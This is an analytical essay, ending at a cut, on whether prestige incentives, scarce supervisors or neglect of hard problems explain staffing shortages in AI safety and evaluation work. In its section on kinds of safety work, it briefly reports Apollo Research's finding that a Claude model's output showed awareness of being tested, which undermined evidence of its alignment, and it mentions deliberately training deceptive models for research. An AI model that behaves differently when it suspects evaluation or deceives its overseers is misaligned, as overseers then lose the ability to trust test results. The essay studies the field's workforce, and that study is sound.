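# Do researchers' preferences for ambitious, prestigious problems leave AI safety and evaluation work short of people?

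## The claim, its four steps and the terms it uses

AI safety work is research, engineering and testing to make AI systems safe, as opposed to more capable. A large part of it is evaluation work, which means measuring what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Many people who do safety work are employed by frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits, government institutes and universities. The field is small, and many employers in it report that they cannot find enough suitable people.

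One explanation points to what researchers find worth doing. Scientists want the respect of other scientists, the argument runs, and respect goes to those who build powerful systems or crack famous problems. Few people win any by maintaining a test suite. Written out, the claim has four steps:

1. Researchers favor problems that bring them recognition.
2. Safety work, and evaluation work in particular, brings less recognition than capability work, meaning research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful or useful.
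3. Able people who would have done safety work therefore go elsewhere, in numbers that matter.
4. Mission framing, which means recruiting people by telling them that the work serves a large purpose, strengthens the pull toward grand problems and away from plain ones.

Each step can be true even if the next is false. Researchers may care a great deal about recognition and still take the job that pays more. The gap in recognition may be real but redirect only a handful of careers. The step about mission framing describes something that strengthens the effect, so the claim would be weaker without it but could still be true.

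It is fairly easy to show that measuring earns less credit than building. In *The Second Half* (2025), an essay on the direction of AI research, Shunyu Yao compared citation counts. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations, while the workshop report for its main benchmark, a translation test, had about 1,300. But people cite methods they use as well as methods they admire, so citations are an imperfect measure of credit. The benchmark also tests capability, so the comparison provides little direct evidence about safety.

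Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted 1,162 papers from the bibliographies of 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. Attack papers outnumbered defense papers 189 to 90 at specialist security venues, but defense papers were slightly more common at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Zhang attributes the imbalance to incentives, because an attacker has to show only one failure, while a defender has to show that a method works across models, datasets and attackers who adapt. Zhang also considers the objection that attack papers may be more common because a young field needs to learn what the threats are. Finding flaws is close to what evaluators do, so a tester who breaks a system in a surprising way may earn plenty of credit, while fixing the flaw or repeating tests that reveal no problems may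 earn little.

Here, "unglamorous work" means necessary work of that sort: building test suites, checking results, maintaining tools and running operations. The neighboring field of AI for social impact has the same trouble with it. In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), an interview study, one participant described doctoral students who spend months on engineering to get a system into use "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper", while their peers publish three papers a year.

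There is also a status gap within AI safety, between research and other work. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, described a "status gradient" that steers people into research and away from founding organizations or training newcomers. Kidd helps run MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, and declared the conflict of interest. A critic replied that the preference for researchers was largely deserved, arguing that the best organizations had founders who also wrote a lot and thought hard about the problems themselves.

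### Prestige and ambition

Prestige here means the recognition that peers give for working on a problem or solving it. A problem's ambition means how large the result would be if the work succeeded and how likely the work is to fail. People often confuse the two, which makes the claim hard to test.

Topping a fashionable benchmark can bring prestige without requiring much ambition. The target is public, the methods are known, and every peer can understand a two-point gain. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research systematically rewards such "hill-climbable" contributions. The history they recount also includes the opposite case. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a rival technique, the support vector machine, outperformed neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and most of the field switched to it. Anyone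 who stayed with neural networks was working on a problem with an enormous payoff but little prestige.

Some safety research is also described as ambitious. In a 2026 forum post, Dan Braun thanked people who had pursued ambitious safety directions that had not worked out, and who "will not have received riches and accolades" for it. Braun's examples of ambitious work include the theory of deep learning and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it is to be a rational agent). Not everyone who replied wanted more ambitious work, and one respondent was still unsure what people mean by "ambitious" because they had seen it applied to projects that seemed quite ordinary.

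The difference between prestige and ambition matters because each motive would leave different work short of people. Researchers who want prestige would avoid both routine testing and obscure theory, and work on whatever their peers currently admire. Researchers who want ambitious problems would also avoid routine testing, but plenty of them would work on theory, which fits poorly with the finding that risky research is rare across the sciences.

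Mission framing is part of how an organization recruits, not part of the research problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents, describes its purpose as publishing evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". The work itself includes a lot of patient measurement. On its recruiting page, METR also promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", so we can't tell from a hire alone whether the person came for the mission, the money or both.

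### The kinds of safety work and who employs people to do it

"Safety work" covers jobs with little in common. The tasks in this table are typical examples.

| Kind of work | A concrete task | Main employers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research: making a system's aims and conduct match what people intend | Train a small model to deceive on purpose, then check whether a proposed method removes the deception | Frontier labs, nonprofits, universities |
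| Evaluation | Write a set of programming tasks, time skilled people on each, and run a new model on all of them | Frontier labs, nonprofits, government institutes |
| Audits | Examine a lab's model from outside and publish a judgment on the lab's safety claims | Nonprofits, government institutes |
| Putting safeguards into products | Adjust a filter until it stops requests for help with weapons but lets chemistry homework through | Frontier labs |
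| Security | Restrict access to the files that hold a trained model, then try to steal them | Frontier labs, some government bodies |
| Operations | Run a hiring round, manage contracts and get salaries out on time | All of them |

An audit is a type of evaluation, and an independent evaluator is an organization outside the labs that tests their models, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls auditing "developing but still immature" and gives the example of Apollo Research, an independent evaluator of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. A person recruited to do audits might therefore work on hard research questions or on routine tasks.

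These jobs draw on different people. MATS Research, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, found that frontier labs treat safety research and building safeguards as separate tracks. An engineer who builds safeguards has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can learn that outside a lab, and the labs mostly fill these posts from their own engineering staff. Security is another separate skill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, cites an analysis in which nearly half the lab posts on one specialist job board called for security skills. Shortages of security engineers and alignment theorists could easily have different causes.

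Employers differ in what they can offer researchers, including prestige. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, DeepMind in the early 2010s gave researchers more resources, protected time and prestige than universities could. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Government posts may require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, as Zurek notes. Prestige comes from the employer as well as the problem, so someone who does safety work at a famous lab may have more of it than someone who does the same work at a nonprofit. A researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a lab has therefore not necessarily left safety work.

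### When a shortage counts as starvation

The claim is that safety and evaluation posts stand empty because researchers prefer more prestigious problems. The test is how many of the vacant posts would fill if peers gave this work as much recognition as capability work, while pay, the number of places and the training on offer stayed the same. If all of them would fill, preferences for prestige explain the whole shortage. If two in ten would fill, those preferences explain a fifth of it, and if none would, the cause lies elsewhere.

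Take an invented evaluator with ten vacancies. It receives 600 applications, finds that four of the applicants meet its bar, and hires all four. Six posts stay open. The proportions are not far-fetched, since Zurek reports (on anecdotal evidence) that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations. The number of hires is the smaller of two quantities, the posts available and the applicants who clear the bar:

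hires = min(10, 4) = 4

Nothing in these figures explains the four.

Suppose first that thirty people within reach could already do the job, but only four of them applied. The other 26 work on capability teams or on more admired safety topics and never looked at the advertisement, and the 596 rejected applicants are mostly students. This is a shortage of interest. If the work carried equal prestige, six of the 26 might well apply, which would fill the posts.

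Suppose instead that only twelve people anywhere have built tests of this kind. Four applied, and the other eight do the same job for other evaluators. The shortage is then caused by a lack of experienced people. Making the work more prestigious could at best move a vacancy from one evaluator to another, at least until someone trains more people.

Or suppose that sixty of the 600 applicants could do the work well after six months beside a senior colleague. The evaluator's two senior people are both fully occupied, so it considers only applicants who need no guidance, and four qualify. The MATS interviews describe organizations that hire only people who can work alone because they cannot spare anyone to supervise juniors. The six people the evaluator still needs are already among the applicants, but it would need a third supervisor, perhaps a fourth, to train them.

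The pass rate is about 0.7% in every version. Neither a large number of applications nor an unfilled job is enough to judge the claim about prestige. It would help to know where the qualified people who did not apply are working, why candidates turn down offers, and how rejected applicants do after training.

Two complications remain even with that information. First, prestigious jobs tend to pay well. A respondent to Kidd described machine-learning jobs in industry as among the most prestigious and most highly paid in the world. If the 26 absentees hold such jobs, salary alone could explain their absence. The test leaves the difference in pay unchanged, so it counts only those who would move for recognition. Second, prestige can affect the number of qualified people over many years. There might have been fifty experienced testers instead of twelve if the work had carried more prestige when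 today's mid-career researchers were choosing a specialty. Supervisors may be scarce partly because, as Kidd argues, the field gives more status to doing research than to building up the field. Researchers' preferences might therefore cause a shortage over a decade even if they don't cause one in this year's hiring round.

People who work on these shortages explain them in three ways. The first is that recognition draws able researchers to capability work and the showier safety topics, leaving too few for testing, auditing and maintenance. The second, which the MATS interviews support, is that plenty of people are willing but the field lacks senior supervisors, posts or competitive pay. The third, which Braun holds, is that jobs and funding push researchers toward modest, incremental projects and leave the hardest alignment problems neglected. Part of the disagreement is about facts: whether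 the qualified people exist and stay away, whether they would come for recognition at present pay, and whether the applicants whom employers now reject would do well under supervision. The rest is about value, because people who disagree about whether one more theorist would do more for safety than one more tester will also disagree about which vacancies amount to a shortage.

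## The case that prestige draws researchers away from safety work

"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work," a practitioner who built AI for healthcare in India told interviewers in 2020. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) used the remark as the title of their study, and it sums up the prestige view well. Data work means collecting, labeling and checking the examples a model learns from. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd made a similar complaint from within AI safety, describing a "status gradient."

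In its strongest form, this view predicts a shortage even in a field full of conscientious researchers, because it doesn't require them to be vain or careless. The people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed knew that data mattered and cared about the communities that would depend on their systems, yet most still ran into serious trouble with neglected data. A researcher can believe that testing is the most useful thing to do and still need a next job, which depends on what a hiring committee can see.

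### How recognition turns into careers

Suppose a doctoral student must choose between inventing a new training method and improving a suite of tests for dangerous advice. If the method works, the student can publish a score that anyone in the field can compare with the previous one, and people who later use the method will cite the paper. The practitioners interviewed in 2020 said that papers about models brought citations, which made people competitive for jobs and for residencies, which are paid training posts at companies. They said improvements to data were hard to track, so employers rarely rewarded them.

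Tests are also at a disadvantage because everyone shares the benefit but hardly anyone sees it. Suppose a tester spends four months checking whether a new model will help someone build a weapon and finds a weakness, which the lab fixes before release. The lab's customers and the public are better off whether or not they paid for the work, but none of them can point to the disaster the tester prevented. If the tester finds no weakness, outsiders can't easily tell whether the search was careful.

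The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit that wants AI systems to be safe by design, call testing crucial for finding failures but write that it "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". They say they want to move the field away from finding and patching failures, toward breakthroughs comparable to the basic building blocks of cryptography. They may well be right about the limits of testing. But those limits also make a test that finds no failures a weak basis for a paper, and an ambitious student who reads RESI's plans can see that its founders hope the field's historic achievements will be breakthroughs of this kind.

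Secrecy further reduces the credit evaluators get. They often have to hide their questions, since a lab that saw them could train its model to pass. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google could not see the prompts. The collaborators published their method but no score, so other researchers can cite only the new technique.

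Job titles are harder to interpret. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace OpenAI's head of safety. This is weak evidence about the standing of safety work, because a senior safety title disappeared but safety staff could equally have gained a more powerful boss.

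Students also copy the people they admire, and the most visible honors go to discovery. Chesterman and Loy (2026) open *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared with David Baker of the University of Washington. Nobody has won a comparable prize for auditing a model. Chesterman and Loy urge universities to stop competing with corporate labs at the frontier and to evaluate and curate knowledge instead. Their advice covers all research, not only AI, and they expect authority to come from judging which findings deserve trust. But they argue this partly because universities can no longer keep up with the labs, which may make evaluation sound like second best.

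If few admired senior researchers do testing, few students will choose it, and ten years later there will be even fewer admired testers for students to follow. This cycle could keep a shortage going long after employers had raised pay.

### What 53 practitioners said about data

The 2020 interviews provide some of the more detailed evidence for the mechanism, although they concern data, not safety testing. Between May and July of that year, Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research interviewed 53 people for about 75 minutes each. All of them built AI for uses in which mistakes can do serious harm, such as detecting cancer or landslides. They were based in, or worked on projects in, India (23 people), the United States (16) and countries in East and West Africa (14). More than half worked at startups. The team recruited through professional networks, mailing lists and referrals, so the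 sample doesn't represent AI practitioners as a whole.

The researchers were looking for "data cascades", their term for data problems that compound and cause harm later. Some models for detecting eye disease, for example, were trained on clean images and failed in use when small specks of dust appeared. A medical robotics project lost four months of data because collaborators changed its format and nobody had kept adequate notes. Some cascades took two or three years to show. At least one cascade was reported by 92% of participants, and 45.3% reported two or more.

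The 92% figure counts people who recalled such a problem during an interview about data problems. It measures how common the problems were, but not how much low prestige contributed to them, because the study had no comparison group of projects that rewarded data work well. Participants also blamed deadlines, clients who wouldn't pay for good data, and university courses that taught with tidy, ready-made datasets.

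About a third of participants (32.1%) described cascades that the researchers traced to conflicting rewards. These cascades were mostly not about prestige, although their category sounds the closest to the prestige view. Many of the people short of rewards were nurses, patrollers and farmers who collected data on top of their usual jobs. One community health worker in India had lost interest in collecting data well because the salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month either way. Participants reported this type of cascade far more often in the African projects (57.1%) than in the American ones (12.5%), which fits tight budgets better than academic prestige.

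The interviews do provide evidence of a gap in recognition, but much less evidence of people leaving. Practitioners said plainly that work on models brought prestige and work on data didn't, and that the data suffered. Often the people who neglected the data were the same people who needed it to be good. Similarly, a lab could fill every post on a safety testing team and still get superficial tests if the team spent its best hours on something publishable, and a count of vacancies wouldn't reveal the problem.

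Some of this has changed since 2020. Leading conferences now have publication tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and there is much more money in the work. A critic wrote in a November 2025 exchange under Kidd's essay that making datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model learns by trial and error) had "only very recently become a highly profitable thing". The critic expected these products to go to the big labs and probably make matters worse. Higher pay for building tasks could even draw people away from evaluation, since those who can write automatically scored tasks can now sell that skill to teams that train models.

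### What machine-learning researchers rewarded in 2022

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who both worked on AI safety, wrote in 2022 that many machine learning researchers pick problems that interest them over problems that are useful. They argued that research attracts people who like novelty, so researchers pass over work that looks boring even when it has more practical value, and that this bias is worst where nobody has a clear measure of success. They added that conference reviewers made this bias worse by preferring complicated methods to simple ones that worked.

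They also showed how unevenly citations are distributed in the field. Among papers that appeared at 12 leading conferences in 2016, the top 1% had received 52.7% of the citations and the bottom half 2.8%. Doctoral students at top universities typically led two papers at such conferences in five or six years. At that rate, a student who spends a year maintaining someone else's test suite gives up about a third of a paper, out of only two to show an employer. The student also loses part of an already small chance of writing one of the few heavily cited papers.

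Safety research had little prestige of its own. By Hendrycks's count, about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2021 concerned safety. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that many researchers disliked the word "safety" unless it was attached to something respectable such as reliability, and that they treated talk of superintelligence as science fiction. They based this account on personal experience because they had no recent survey, and it has dated quickly, since researchers with established reputations in cryptography now put "superintelligence" in the name of their institute.

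The same account includes a serious difficulty for the prestige view. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that machine learning advances through measurement, that the first step on any new problem is to define a good metric, and that datasets outlast the methods people try on them. ImageNet, an old collection of labeled pictures, still guided research after most of the earlier techniques for recognizing images had become obsolete. Hendrycks became known partly for writing tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that became a standard measure of language models. Machine learning clearly rewards people who write tests that everyone else wants to beat, but it offers much less to those who run the tests on one model after another or correct the answer keys.

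### One more senior job at a lab

An employer's prestige may also keep senior people in jobs where they add least. Geoffrey Irving remarked in July 2026 that staff at frontier labs overrate an additional senior lab job relative to a unique leadership post in a nonprofit or government group. The reason is presumably that a famous lab can usually find another candidate for a senior post, while a small institute without a research director may have to drop a whole line of work.

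Irving had made that move himself. After leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, he joined the UK AI Security Institute, and in *Why I joined AISI* he argued that coordination was "important and under-resourced". In *Reflections on AISI*, he later called the institute "my favourite job to date" and gave family reasons for leaving. By the time of the July remark, he was cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on the alignment of superintelligence, according to his introduction on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. In that interview, recorded on June 29, Tom Reed described Resolution's program as "a portfolio of neglected research bets". Irving therefore had an interest in persuading senior lab staff to look at nonprofits, though he had acted on the same belief years before he had a nonprofit to staff.

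Prestige is only one possible reason for the error Irving describes. Lab staff may overrate lab jobs because their peers admire those jobs, but they may also be thinking of the pay, the computing power, or the chance to influence decisions about the most capable models. Many senior lab jobs are safety jobs, so a good director whom a nonprofit loses to a lab may still work on safety.

### Evaluators who are already famous

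The careers of safety researchers seem to be the strongest evidence against the prestige view. According to Transformer, researchers worried about catastrophic risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. A good safety paper can therefore earn its author a reputation without recognition from mainstream conferences. Getting into the field is also highly competitive. Kidd's training program, MATS, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

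Evaluation also attracts prominent people and does not seem to be a low-status field. In January 2026, according to MINT, Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier labs. Paul Christiano, who has worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September and sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. In the podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution called UK AISI probably "the most situationally aware government entity in the world" and said it had roughly 100 technical experts.

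People who hold the prestige view can reply that these evaluators were famous before they took up evaluation. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, and the podcast introduced Irving as a pioneer of machine learning who had written seminal papers. Brundage was already well known from OpenAI. A junior tester can't count on earning the same standing by running tests. The separate ecosystem doesn't help much, because by Kidd's account its status goes to researchers and prolific writers. Even METR, one of the best-known evaluation organizations, has trouble hiring.

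The reply is only partly convincing. A 25-year-old applicant has little reason to care how Irving became famous, because a job under a famous director looks good on a résumé whatever the director did before. Well-known leaders should make it easier for their own organizations to recruit, even for unglamorous jobs.

The reply also narrows the claim to say that repeated testing, checking and upkeep lack prestige, rather than safety work in general. If that is why posts go unfilled, an evaluator offering equal pay should find it easier to hire someone to design new tests than to keep the old ones running. If evaluators can readily find engineers for the upkeep and are mainly short of people who can lead research, low prestige is probably not the reason their posts stay empty.

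## The case that places and supervisors are scarce, not willing researchers

Employers in AI safety mostly say that they are short of people who can lead. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, which covers technical research, policy and communications, hiring managers had the most difficulty finding people who could run a project on their own and who cared deeply about the risks.

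If the field turns away capable applicants because it has too few supervisors and jobs, making testing more prestigious would attract more applicants but not fill many more jobs.

### What employers told MATS

The most detailed evidence comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS in late 2025. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organizations represented, which included frontier labs, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks and government bodies. Teichman called the result a "synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". The synthesis rarely gives the number of interviewees who agreed on a point, and its findings on governance rest on fewer interviews than those on technical work.

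According to Teichman, a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so many organizations hire only people who can work alone. They want to be nearly certain about each hire because a bad one would use up attention they can't spare. Employers therefore rely more on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a colleague whose standards they know, than on credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

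This weakens one part of the prestige view, that publishing papers leads to jobs. A tester who has never published could still get a post on a respected mentor's recommendation. Labs also consider outside candidates for safety research if they have special expertise, such as evaluating language models, the example Teichman gives. But the recommendation has to come from someone with an established reputation, so whom a junior researcher has worked for still matters a good deal.

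Some larger organizations, by contrast, had the capacity to grow but couldn't hire because of internal rules about headcount. More applicants or supervisors wouldn't help them.

MATS has a stake in this diagnosis. It trains junior researchers, asked for donations at the end of the report, and could supply one of the things Teichman recommends, a standard evaluation from a mentor that each trainee would take with them. Employers may also find it more comfortable to blame a shortage of senior people than their own pay or hiring procedures. Interviews with employers can't show how the people they rejected would have performed.

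### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

Teichman describes demand in terms of three types of researcher, which MATS Research had drawn up from 31 earlier interviews in 2024.

| Type | What the person does | Demand in late 2025 | What employers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly within an existing line of research and uses the results to choose the next ones | Highest among technical employers | Less need for juniors who only carry out experiments, within two to five years |
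| Connector | Links theory to experiment and starts new lines of research | Low | More value within two years |
| Amplifier | Knows the research well enough to contribute, but mainly manages people and projects | Growing | Further growth, especially in governance |

Most people fit more than one type, and a person's type has little to do with how admired they are. MATS counts Paul Christiano as a Connector and Ethan Perez, a prolific experimenter, as an Iterator, and both are well known. Much evaluation work seems to suit Iterators.

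The forecasts are less reliable than the account of current demand. Most of the technical organizations in Teichman's study expected Connectors to become more valuable as AI took over routine experiments. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd thought Amplifiers would probably be the most in demand within a year or two. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

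The 2024 interviews contain some evidence that applicants prefer ambitious problems. Few employers wanted Connectors, but many inexperienced people who hoped to become Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programs. Kidd said on the podcast that "everyone wants to be an ideas guy", but hardly anybody wants to hire one. More recent applications suggest that not everyone is holding out for the visionary role. Of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 1,683 chose the track for experimental work and 687 chose theory, and applicants could choose both.

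AI tools have made employers more reluctant to take juniors. Teichman's interviewees found that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by an AI system, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. A novice can now produce an experiment much faster, but a senior person still has to judge whether it is any good. If employers respond by training fewer juniors, they will later have fewer people to promote into supervision.

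### Thousands of fellows and some empty places

Most newcomers to safety research try to enter through fellowships, which are temporary placements, usually with a mentor. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers 38 people who run organizations in the field. Asked how applicants should prepare, they repeatedly named the same few programs, including MATS.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, by Zurek, reported in spring 2026 that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet forecast that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows would finish such programs that year. The acceptance rates come from Zurek's own research, which was still unpublished. The forecast is also hard to compare with the size of the field, because the latest good estimate of that size Zurek could find dated from 2023.

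Acceptance rates also exaggerate how many people the field turns away, because people apply to several programs. Suppose ten fellowships have 30 places each and the same 1,000 people apply to all ten. Each program accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody receives two offers, 300 of the 1,000 people, or 30%, get a place.

Figures for a single program avoid this problem. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. Early screening reduced them to 804, largely to keep the number small enough for mentors to review. Mentors then ranked 189 people they would consider taking, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The 63 are the clearest cases of people a mentor might have taken if there had been room, and adding them would have made the cohort 50% larger. It is harder to tell why mentors didn't rank the other 615 people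 they reviewed. Some were surely not good enough, but others may have been left out because a mentor with two places has little reason to rank a fifteenth candidate.

Selection at this stage is also rather noisy. In a broader analysis of its intakes, MATS (2026) found that the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterward. Some rejected applicants would therefore probably have done as well as those accepted. However, only admitted fellows have ratings, and comparing only people who passed a filter tends to make the filter look weaker than it is. MATS also concluded that the quality of a cohort depends more on who applies than on how applications are scored, which counts somewhat against the idea that many excellent researchers are rejected.

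According to Zurek's review, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so places can't be the only thing in short supply. For policy fellowships, the likely reason is that too few applicants meet the basic requirements, though the evidence is again Zurek's unpublished research. Overworked reviewers may also miss good candidates, since a few programs receive thousands of applications for each intake. Someone who believes the prestige view could add that the best candidates never applied because they were on capability teams, and these figures don't rule that out.

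Willing mentors aren't always scarce either. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reported that MATS took every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. MATS selects mentors partly for quality and for variety of research, and someone who can guide a fellow for three months may have no salaried post to offer afterward. So the field may have enough people who want to supervise but too few whom employers trust and who have money and posts to offer.

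Zurek found that, above the junior level, research managers and senior operations staff such as chiefs of staff were particularly hard to hire. One vacancy in these roles can stop an organization from taking on several researchers. The evidence about operations comes from unpublished data and five unpublished interviews. Zurek had worked in the field for only four months. Zurek also relied heavily on material from MATS, so the agreement with Teichman is not independent confirmation.

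### Twenty supervisors and 300 applicants

An invented example shows why a shortage of supervisors can make the number of applicants almost irrelevant. Suppose that a field has 20 supervisors, each of whom can train three juniors at a time, and 300 applicants who would do the work well after training. The number of juniors it can take is the smaller of the two limits:

juniors hired = min(300, 20 × 3) = 60

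Suppose 300 qualified, willing people apply for 60 places, so 240 are turned away. If testing became as admired as building powerful models and the number of qualified applicants doubled to 600, the field would still hire 60. Low prestige would reduce hiring only if it cut the number of qualified applicants below 60, a fall of more than 80%. One more supervisor would immediately make room for three more people.

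This result depends heavily on the figure of three people per supervisor. In the discussion of its 2024 report, MATS Research estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. At that rate, the 20 supervisors could take 100 to 200. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. With 18 each, the supervisors could take 360, and the field would run out of applicants before it ran out of places.

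But a manager with 18 reports can give each of them little more than two hours a week, even if the manager does nothing else. That may be enough for people who already know what they are doing. Kidd mentioned the large teams to explain why labs want hires who can soon lead others, and why people with moderate retraining often can't get jobs. Employers had the money and a clear need, he said, but "people are not at our bar". On this account, the bar is high partly because supervision is scarce, and an applicant who falls short of it may still be one of the 300.

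Prestige could also affect the supply of supervisors. Suppose five more people could supervise safety work but join capability teams because that work is more admired. If equal recognition led them to switch, the field could train 15 more juniors, three for each new supervisor. Recognition would then help much more by attracting supervisors than by attracting applicants, which would make very little difference.

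### Why senior people are scarce

Senior people may be scarce today because earlier cohorts chose more prestigious work, or because capable people prefer doing research to managing it. The second explanation has better evidence. Zurek agrees with Kidd that AI safety rewards researchers more than leaders, whereas in most companies and political parties people compete to be in charge. Students who run university AI safety groups would make natural managers, but most want to become researchers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* calls operations and management neglected and concedes that such work "might seem less exciting".

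People who blame the lack of supervisors can reply that a fast-growing organization will be short of experienced staff whatever kind of work researchers admire. If a team triples every year, loses nobody and hires only beginners, then after three years at most one member in 27 has three years' experience. If it doubles every year, the share is one in eight. According to Kidd, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling.

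The reply works less well for the field as a whole. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimated that "deployed research talent" grows by only 25% a year. At that rate, on the same assumptions, about half the researchers would have three years' experience. Three years may not be enough to make a good supervisor, and many experienced people may have left or never wanted the job. Still, growth can't fully explain the shortage of supervisors, and a preference for research over management could well be another cause.

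That preference may have little to do with prestige. Some people simply like research, and Zurek notes that technical posts tend to pay better than the jobs that build up the field. Even where prestige is the cause, the low standing of management discourages potential supervisors. Giving more credit to people who write and maintain tests would not change that low standing.

Employers may also be searching too narrowly for managers. Zurek describes a choice between committed juniors and experienced outsiders who don't share the mission, and says that moving from business into a senior operations post can take enormous effort. One reader was astounded that the field saw so few candidates from outside its own community, when environmental, labor and health movements employ tens of thousands of experienced organizers. In 2024, MATS Research found that Amplifiers were in good supply in the general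 job market, and reported that organizations often succeeded with hires who had little previous exposure to AI safety.

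## The case that the hardest alignment problems are the neglected ones

Some researchers think AI safety would still be in trouble if every vacancy were filled, because most people in the field work on the wrong problems. John Wentworth, who mainly works on theory, makes this case bluntly in his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*. It opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". Wentworth thinks most safety researchers similarly work where they can make progress and neglect the problems on which humanity's survival may depend.

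The prestige view blames researchers for chasing grand problems, but on Wentworth's account they avoid them.

### Wentworth's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. A few hard problems are probably bottlenecks for aligning superintelligence, and most alignment research doesn't bring anyone closer to solving them.
2. Easy problems produce visible results within months and hard ones usually don't, so researchers and funders drift toward the easy ones.
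3. AI labs adopt whichever theory of safety lets them keep building.
4. Newcomers who catch sight of a hard problem tend to flinch and go back to an easier one.
5. Making headway takes roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, while the field recruits mostly from student clubs whose members don't have it.

Wentworth concludes that the field should recruit people with that level of knowledge and let them form a mostly separate community.

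He illustrates the second premise with two invented graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on give a false picture. She learns why the problem is so hard, correctly decides that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He builds something small, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. As this repeats, the field comes to consist mostly of people like Bob, although nobody has shown that his problem matters more.

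The flinching happens earlier, in the researcher's head. A third character, Carol, realizes that tampered sensors could hide the failures she needs to learn from. She briefly wonders whether anyone could do without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to an easier version of the problem. She may tell herself that the easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks she usually doesn't consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. So peer approval matters in this account too, although it rewards modest work.

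The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Wentworth doesn't defend in the essay. He refers readers to earlier posts and concedes that the same selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The other premises could explain why a field neglects its hardest problems, but they can't establish that the neglect is a mistake.

That depends on the odds as well as the stakes. Suppose that solving Alice's problem would be worth 1,000 times as much as Bob's result, and that Bob has a one in five chance of success. If a typical newcomer has a one in 10,000 chance of solving Alice's problem, the expected values are:

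hard problem: 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1
easy problem: 1 × 1/5 = 0.2

The typical newcomer should join Bob. Someone with a one in 1,000 chance at the hard problem should join Alice, because its expected value rises to 1, five times that of the easy one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Wentworth cares so much about whom the field recruits. They also illustrate why a later reviewer of the essay could call much of what it criticizes "correct prioritization by tractability".

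### What the critics said

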